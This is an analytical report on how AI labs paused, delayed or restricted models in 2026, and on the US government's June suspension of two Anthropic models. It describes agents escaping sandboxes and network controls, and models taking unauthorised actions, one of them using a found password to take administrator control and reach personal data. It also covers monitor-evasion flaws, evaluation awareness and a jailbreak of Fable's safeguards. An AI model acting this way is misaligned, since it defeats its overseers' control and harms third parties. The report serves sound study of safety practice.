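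A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that OpenAI still intended to sell the model.

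Further tests supported the forecast. Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of exploiting known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, a rating it had never given a model before.

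OpenAI released the model two days later, after concluding that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later to people who defend computer systems. The commercial stakes were high. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 chips, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

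The case for release depended partly on alignment tests. OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left nearby systems open as bait. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

The result was less impressive in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, where Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. In Astra's system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI also warns that such results are limited by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, which may make it behave better than it otherwise would. Testers learn little from a trap that the model can spot. The simulation drew on ordinary work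 and is probably a better guide to how Astra behaves, though a model might recognise a simulation too.

### The September pause

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions that should have kept it offline. Its task was to answer a question about a blogger from a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and used it to reach a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France, got the right answer, and then sent 18 more questions.

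The incident did little harm, but it undermined the company's argument that the training was safe. In a report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitors raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's rule allows 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, so if this was one of them, staff took about five times as long as allowed.

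OpenAI first stopped only the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems for other gaps. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

Press accounts differ on what led to the wider pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that it came hours after another disclosure, on 25 September. OpenAI had said it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal websites went beyond their instructions. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission's site and posted it elsewhere online. The bad publicity may have affected when OpenAI announced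 the pause, but in its report the company attributed the decision to the failure on 20 September. OpenAI's conditions for restarting concerned network controls, which also fits that explanation.

The pause ended on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the day of the incident. The wider stop began some time between that day and 25 September, so it may have lasted only about six days. During the stop, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, then resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models.

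The agents' findings are the best argument that the pause was worthwhile, because the other routes would have stayed open if OpenAI had repaired only the gap from 20 September and carried on. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet in the repaired systems that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice.

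The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. OpenAI had set the conditions for ending the pause and decided for itself that it had met them. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

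### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the September pause was still in force, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, relaying the story, said the company did so because the model sometimes took actions it wasn't authorised to take during internal tests.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for this quality and called it the company's most aligned model to date. If the press reports are right, the improvement did not carry over reliably to the next version, and a lab can't assume that an update to a well-behaved model needs less testing. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell short or whether OpenAI had raised its standard after the September incident. If it had, the original Astra might have failed the same tests.

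### What prompted action, and how quickly

Three of the five decisions followed incidents. An incident is persuasive evidence because it shows what the model can do, but that evidence comes only after the event, and in the Hugging Face case other companies bore part of the harm. OpenAI became much faster at responding. It needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing in June and July, and hours to stop the run in September. But the September incident was far simpler, with one agent and a monitor designed to catch it.

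In both incidents, it was unclear who should stop a run and when. After the first, OpenAI published a promise on 26 August to set clearer rules on when to raise concerns, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart work. Less than four weeks later, its staff were again unsure whether a run should continue.

OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra when it thought the model might be Critical, over three weeks before it was sure, which shows that a lab can act on a forecast. This is weaker evidence that a forecast is enough by itself, because the company was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack and gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the only one of the five that apparently began with a failed alignment test. In principle, that is the best time to act, because the lab has seen the bad behaviour and nobody outside has yet suffered from it.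 But this works only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use, and evaluation awareness puts that in doubt.

### The cost, and the rivals' unknown standards

OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified either. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of starting training late, which is larger and less visible.

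In a later statement on limits to superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It added that it increasingly has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. The same uncertainty made delay hard to judge in the earlier example of a lab and its less careful rival. A pause as short as 11 days is easier to justify, since a rival can't gain much in that time.

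OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful labs don't fall behind. As a first step, it has published its own progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company has an interest in describing its pauses as expensive, because this strengthens its case for rules that would also bind its competitors. It is plausible that the pauses were expensive, but nobody outside the company can compare Astra's release date, 3 September, with an original schedule.

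Some of the missing information is for other companies to release. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would be as open as it could, but that other companies would decide what to disclose about weaknesses agents had found in their systems, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

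## How Anthropic, Google and Meta decided to delay models in 2026

Labs other than OpenAI also held work back in 2026. Anthropic restricted, paused or postponed something at least five times, and Google and Meta each held back a model. Anthropic explained its decisions publicly, sometimes months later, and judged for itself when each delay could end.

| Anthropic's decision | What stopped | What continued | What ends it |
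|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting Mythos Preview, April | Public release | Use by chosen customers | Ended in June, by Amodei's account |
| Pauses after the July disclosures | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models; higher-risk RL training | Other RL training | New monitoring, and manual review of some training tasks |
| Delaying the next model | Pretraining, from November to January | Smaller-scale research; sale of current models | Enough progress on security and alignment |
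| Holding newer models | General release | Sale of models already released | Better misuse classifiers |
| The 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Safety and security research | 14 days after training |

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of cybersecurity concerns. Gizmodo reports that around the same time, the company moved about 150 product engineers and other staff to work on security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic later said this company-wide effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The decision may therefore have slowed later models as well as sales of Mythos.

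In an October post on X quoted by Tech Trenches, Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the delay began about two months before the public heard of it. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Using a model without permission is less serious than stealing its weights, but the episode suggests that a restricted release protects people only as well as the lab controls access.

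### The pauses after the July disclosures

In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It stopped outside organisations from running such tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped running its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier RL environments, the practice tasks on which a model is scored during training. Anthropic made these pauses public on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had already announced its own pause.

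Anthropic's share prospectus later described incidents of this kind involving four models. A testing partner had left the models connected to the internet despite instructions to disable access. An early version of one model was given an impossible task. While it kept trying, it found a stored password, took administrator control of an outside system, changed settings and reached someone's personal data, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours, which suggests that nobody was watching them closely.

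Anthropic found no evidence that the models were deliberately trying to escape human oversight. Some of the behaviour may have a fairly innocent explanation, because Anthropic normally runs these tests offline and tells the model so, and a model that believes it is offline might mistake a real server for part of the exercise. Anthropic still called the behaviour misalignment in a later assessment, and admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of anything so severe. It has since added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model gives up or breaks the rules. OpenAI's agents also behaved worst on tasks that may have been impossible, so the two companies seem to have found the same weakness separately.

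To restart the training, Anthropic built a classifier to flag suspicious behaviour and took care not to give models a reason to evade it. A model that loses points whenever a monitor raises an alarm may learn to hide the behaviour instead of dropping it. By 31 August most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others an updated classifier. These are the most concrete restart conditions Anthropic attached to any of its delays, because its staff can tell whether a review has taken place.

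While outside testing was halted, Anthropic lost some of its evidence about safety, because it uses external partners partly to assess its models independently. It is unclear when the halt ended. Gizmodo noted that the post of 31 August gave no date. *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, an undated piece from Captain Compliance, treats the tests as having restarted under new controls, including systems that can end a test before an unauthorised action happens.

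### The delay to pretraining

The autumn delay had no such trigger. Amodei wrote in the 30 November essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym, that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" for its next generation of models than it had at the time.

The closest Amodei comes to giving evidence is a count of security flaws. Mathur reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 in its internal systems, and that Amodei thought this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flaws were serious. Because the flaws had been fixed, it could also support an argument that the company was already safe enough to start.

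Anthropic planned to use the time to build tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and revise its RL environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. Before using a significant new training method, it would check the method's effect on safety and monitorability, which is how well people can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the earlier staff moves as indefinite, so they may slow Anthropic's capabilities research for longer than the six-week delay does.

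Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that smaller-scale internal research continues during the delay. Researchers can keep improving the methods for the postponed run, so the delay probably sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. The delay does not affect the current models, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so customers lose nothing immediately.

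Amodei said Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). That condition depends on the judgement of people who also want the model. Anthropic could have made it firmer by naming a test in advance, such as requiring that a hired team of attackers fail to reach the model's weights.

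### What Anthropic had told investors

Anthropic had disclosed the delay five weeks before the essay, in its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. In the risk section, the company said it had delayed pretraining its next base model by over a month to better protect the weights from theft. Anthropic postponed the start of a run rather than interrupting one, although Hindustan Times describes the delay as a pause in training.

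The two accounts are compatible, since a delay from November to January is longer than a month, but they give different reasons. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) and the other reports of the prospectus mention only theft, while the essay gives alignment as a second purpose. Anthropic may have added that aim during November, or it may have given investors only the main reason. The tone also differs. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, whereas in November Amodei presented the same delay as an example for the industry.

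The filing date shows that Anthropic chose to delay before METR published its estimate of the company's doubled pace on 5 November, so the published estimate could not have prompted the decision. But METR had been working inside the company since 12 August, so its staff could have shared early findings.

Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and thought it played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay is a partial exception, since no rival had to match it. Anthropic has reasons to sound ordinary to investors, as its chief executive does to sound responsible when writing about regulation. The prospectus is the safer guide to the facts that both documents cover, because a false statement in it carries legal risk.

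### The hold on newer models

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect and block harmful requests, did not meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause would delay some launches. Anthropic had separately limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

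The six-week delay applies to a model that did not exist yet, while the hold on finished models has no end date and lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic loses money sooner from the hold because it could already be selling the finished models. Some news reports confused these decisions. Johnson described a six-week pause in the release of the latest model, and Nolan's headline gave a similar impression.

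Critics reply that Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches concludes that every product due to earn money that quarter arrived on schedule. The hold may have begun after the November launches, or it may cover only more capable models. Either way, customers had little reason to notice it by the end of November.

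The continued releases are consistent with the reason Anthropic gave, since a lab worried about theft or misuse of a stronger model can still sell weaker ones. But the releases also show that Anthropic protected its current income and accepted delays mainly to later products.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a rule for its own research. Lotz reports that the company will not use any model that "advances the frontier" for research meant to make future models more capable until 14 days after training ends. Security and alignment researchers may use the model as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

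Amodei wants people to have time to study each new model first because he thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successor without human help, though it cannot yet. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic had warned investors that models could pass hard-to-detect flaws on to their successors, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them.

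The faster a lab develops models, the more a fixed wait slows it down. If a lab needs six months to get from one frontier model to the next, a 14-day wait adds at most about 8%. If AI cut that time to two weeks, the same wait would double it. Labs lose even less time today because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. The experiment is mainly practice for when development is faster, and Amodei wants a law that would impose a much longer wait.

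Even so, the rule restrains work that Anthropic's business depends on. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Anthropic would therefore be tempted to interpret the rule narrowly. It decides which models advance the frontier and which projects count as safety work, and some projects could count as either safety or capabilities work. For instance, a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning could make the model both safer and more capable.

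Tech Trenches complains that Amodei did not say whether anyone would check the 14 days, record which projects used the new model, or publish the record. Anthropic could do all of this with little extra effort. Johnson reports that evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are already embedded there with "employee-like access". These evaluators could inspect the records, and Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends.

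### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

The pretraining delay is harder to check because it depends on a date only Anthropic knew, and outsiders won't see when pretraining begins. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay could mean very little even if Anthropic acted in good faith. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Its computers would then be as busy as before, and the gap between pretraining runs would have occurred anyway.

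Other commenters thought a fake delay was unlikely. One expected an employee to expose it, and another thought Anthropic would be sacrificing trust for very little gain. Both arguments are stronger against an outright lie than against exaggeration. Schedules for large training runs often slip, and a company could honestly believe it had chosen a delay that technical problems would have forced a few weeks later.

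The prospectus makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay entirely, and the staff transfers would be hard to fake in front of so many employees. But neither shows that the run would otherwise have started six weeks before January. To check that, an evaluator would need the original schedule and records of what the computers did instead. For its next delay, Anthropic could give its embedded evaluators the schedule in advance and let them report any change.

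Tech Trenches also finds the timing suspicious, since Anthropic's warnings this year have tended to come close to a product launch or a financing event. The writer admits he cannot prove anyone planned this. The timing is weak evidence, because Anthropic releases models and raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will come close to one or the other.

### The cost Anthropic claims, and the rise in its shares

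Amodei defends the delays as part of a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and rivals then copy them. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He concedes that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field. He writes that he would stop altogether if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

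He argues that the company's record supports the strategy, because it has often given up revenue or part of its lead. He calls six weeks a very substantial delay, given how close together the US labs are. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But this assumes that rivals lose no time themselves, and OpenAI also delayed training for safety reasons that autumn, as a LessWrong commenter pointed out. Anthropic therefore probably lost less than six weeks relative to OpenAI.

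Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice. He objects more strongly to the overall trade-off. He believes Anthropic's own standards are still far too low, and if so, encouraging rivals to match them does not make up for also encouraging them to move faster.

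Investors did not behave as if the delay would hurt. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, according to WPXI. It is tempting to conclude that safety delays are good for a share price, but several other things happened at once:

- The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.
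- Unconfirmed rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.
- Amodei's essay also described how Claude was helping Anthropic to replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day, so investors were clearly reacting to more than the delay.
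- The shares had traded for only 11 days and had been volatile. Anthropic's value reached $2 trillion on its first day and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion, as Scripps News reports.

Investors who had read the prospectus had also known about the delay for five weeks, so a rise on the day of the essay can't measure the delay's cost. The rise might reflect relief that the delay was no longer than expected, but the index purchases alone make that a guess.

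### Google's staged release and Meta's delay

Google restricted access to a new model but did not delay development to a comparable degree. It announced the frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first limited who could use it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking account of Amodei's essay, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when it launched Gemini 4 Neon. Google says Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents.

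A restricted launch can give a company evidence from a few users before many people have access, but it can also be an ordinary way to introduce a product when computing power is scarce. The later releases suggest that whatever Google learned from Argon's first users did not slow it down for long. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the same development that Amodei cites as a reason for waiting.

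Google's releases came before Amodei's November essay, so they are not evidence of whether his example will influence Google. They do give Anthropic reason to worry about being overtaken, because its next model had not begun pretraining when Google launched Neon, and it was holding back some of its finished models.

Meta delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay on 15 September, three days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports both remarks. On this view, each company can fix its own models when necessary without coordinating with the others.

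That position is reasonable if the main danger comes from faults a lab can find and fix in its own product, and if a short delay does the lab little harm. It is less convincing for a lab with a small lead, which may lose customers or influence to a less careful rival while it waits. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company will sometimes delay a model voluntarily, but not that Meta would do so if it meant losing the lead.

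## How the US government suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026

Google, Meta and Anthropic chose these delays themselves, but the US government imposed one in June 2026. Anthropic switched off two models within hours, although it thought the evidence against them was weak. Most of the public account comes from unnamed officials and company insiders, who contradict one another on several points.

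### The release, and a relationship already under strain

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards and limited Mythos 5 to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important computer systems. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

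Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic said none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. The company warned that narrower jailbreaks were still possible, because no developer can currently prevent all of them. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official criticized Anthropic for releasing the model even though it knew a jailbreak could happen.

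Anthropic also said that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and the government had not objected. When no law requires approval, a company can easily mistake a lack of objection for approval.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A second dispute was over access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to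 Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

Axios reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this second dispute, a couple of weeks before it used them. The Post reports that the NSA was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The government acted within a day of hearing from Amazon, but it seems to have already had export controls in mind.

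### How the finding reached the Treasury Secretary

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable that week. They found a way of wording requests that got past some of the model's safeguards. Fable then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he mentioned the finding, and that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

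Politico's source gave a different account, which Nolan (2026) repeats in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. In that account, the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, so officials were already looking for problems when Jassy called.

Bessent therefore heard about the finding from a chief executive, who had heard about it from his researchers. Amazon also shared a written report with the administration, but Axios doesn't name any official who read it before the order. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every lab's frontier models, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's. The Treasury may not have passed this broader concern on to the Commerce Department. Or officials may have considered and rejected it, since one of them told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set.

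### Friday 12 June

By Friday the matter had reached President Trump. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, told him the problem needed a fast solution, and warned that a letter was coming, according to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable | An official, to Axios |
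| 1:00 pm | A caller gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| 2:30 pm | The deadline passes | Follows from the 90-minute limit |
| 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| That night | Amodei calls Lutnick about the letter | A US official, to Axios |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

Officials described the order as a last resort. They told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them, and that Bessent had told Amodei he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's side denies refusing to resolve the issue. A source at the company said the 90-minute demand came with no details and no earlier warning of a threat to national security.

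The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Even on Anthropic's timetable, the letter came more than four hours after the 1 pm call and almost three hours after the deadline. Officials could therefore honestly describe hours of requests, while Anthropic employees honestly described a 90-minute ultimatum. Amodei spent some of Friday's calls arguing that the bypass was narrow, which an impatient listener might well have taken as a refusal. The accounts of the morning are harder to reconcile. Officials may have discussed the bypass before 1 pm without calling it a threat to national security, but if they didn't, one side's account is wrong.

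On 18 June, a bipartisan group of four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask when the government had first raised its concerns and through what channel (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had received the factual basis for those concerns and a chance to fix the problem.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reporters who saw the letter describe its reasoning differently. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn, reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or similar countries getting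 hold of the models. The reports could both be accurate if Lutnick named the kind of danger that his legal ground required but gave no facts about it.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut down both models worldwide. The US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising this would happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended the worldwide shutdown, even though the letter restricted only foreigners.

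### What officials tested before the order

Government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before 9 June. The US official also told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The article gives no date for these tests, which may have come before the letter or during the talks that followed.

At the House hearing in July, Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Jeffrey Kessler, Commerce's export control chief, about reports that Jassy had raised concerns before the letter. According to S&P Global, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the reports but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He attributed it to the government's own evaluation.

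Kessler's testimony doesn't strictly contradict the reports about Jassy, since Jassy's call could have prompted a decision that officials then based on other evidence. But Kessler didn't describe the tests or say when they took place. If the evaluation was finished before 9 June, it had not led officials to stop the release, so something else must have changed their minds by Friday. Amazon's finding is the obvious candidate. If testers did the evaluation after Jassy's call, they had less than a day and could hardly have done more than reproduce the bypass.

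The testers would have had time that day to give other models the same tasks, which would have shown whether Fable did anything the other models couldn't. Anthropic had done a quick version of this comparison by the time it replied publicly on the evening of 12 June. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter.

Anthropic then ran a fuller comparison, in which several less capable models found the same flaws as Fable. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. On this evidence, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, but others can repeat the test.

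The comparison doesn't show what a better bypass might unlock. Fable has the same abilities as Mythos behind a set of filters, and Amazon's researchers got past some of those filters within two days of the release. An official could reasonably fear that someone else would soon get further, even if the flaws in Amazon's report were trivial.

Anthropic says it set the filters to also block many harmless requests, so that a jailbreak has to cross a wide safety margin before it reaches anything dangerous. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class. It classes Amazon's method as minor. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, Amazon's success was poor evidence that anyone was close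 to unlocking the abilities Anthropic had restricted to Mythos users.

### Suspicions about China

The bypass doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. That model had fewer safeguards to get around, and only vetted organisations could use it.

Albergotti (2026) reports a second motive in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A person familiar with the matter told him that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

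The suspicion fits the order better than the jailbreak does, because it would also explain the inclusion of Mythos, the legal ground about foreign military intelligence, and the earlier anger over the list of users. If it was the main reason, Amodei spent Friday addressing the wrong concern, and no comparison with other models could have changed the outcome. But the suspicion rests on one anonymous source, and Sacks publicly mentioned only the jailbreak.

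### What ended the suspension

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think is impossible.

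The talks then became more technical. The US official told Axios that Anthropic had wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA found its fixes inadequate and the company made more changes. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, went through the models' behavior under stress line by line with government specialists. The specialists got far better evidence than Bessent could have got by telephone, but only after the models had gone offline.

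On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), he found "appropriate safeguards" for these users but did not mention Fable. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, citing the export control bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable became available again on 1 July.

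The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, and passes them to an older model. The 99% figure covers only one known method, so it doesn't show how well Fable would resist new ones. Officials therefore seem to have accepted much less than the unbreakable safeguards they had reportedly asked for.

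Anthropic's promises dealt more with future problems. Besides the commitments in Lutnick's final letter, the company offered to give designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for government research. According to DW, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

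Better relations may also have helped. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that the solution might simply be "an attitude fix". A Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026) credits Amodei's hands-off role in the talks with reducing friction, though another source told Axios that he never stepped aside. The public record doesn't show whether the classifier, the promises or the better relations mattered most, because they all came within the same two weeks.

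Anthropic has also begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A chief executive could accurately relay such a score to a cabinet member by phone. However, labs would benefit from low scores, so government testers would need to check them.

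### Speed, personal access and the export power

The Commerce Department took less than a day to suspend the models and 18 days to lift the suspension. Lutnick could issue the letter without formal approval from other departments, but lifting the suspension required agreement from CAISI, the NSA and, according to the US official, various agency heads. This imbalance makes sense if leaving a dangerous model on sale is much worse than suspending a safe one. But it also means a mistaken suspension can take weeks to undo, and Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". An order that lapsed after a few days unless testers confirmed the danger would have given the same immediate protection.

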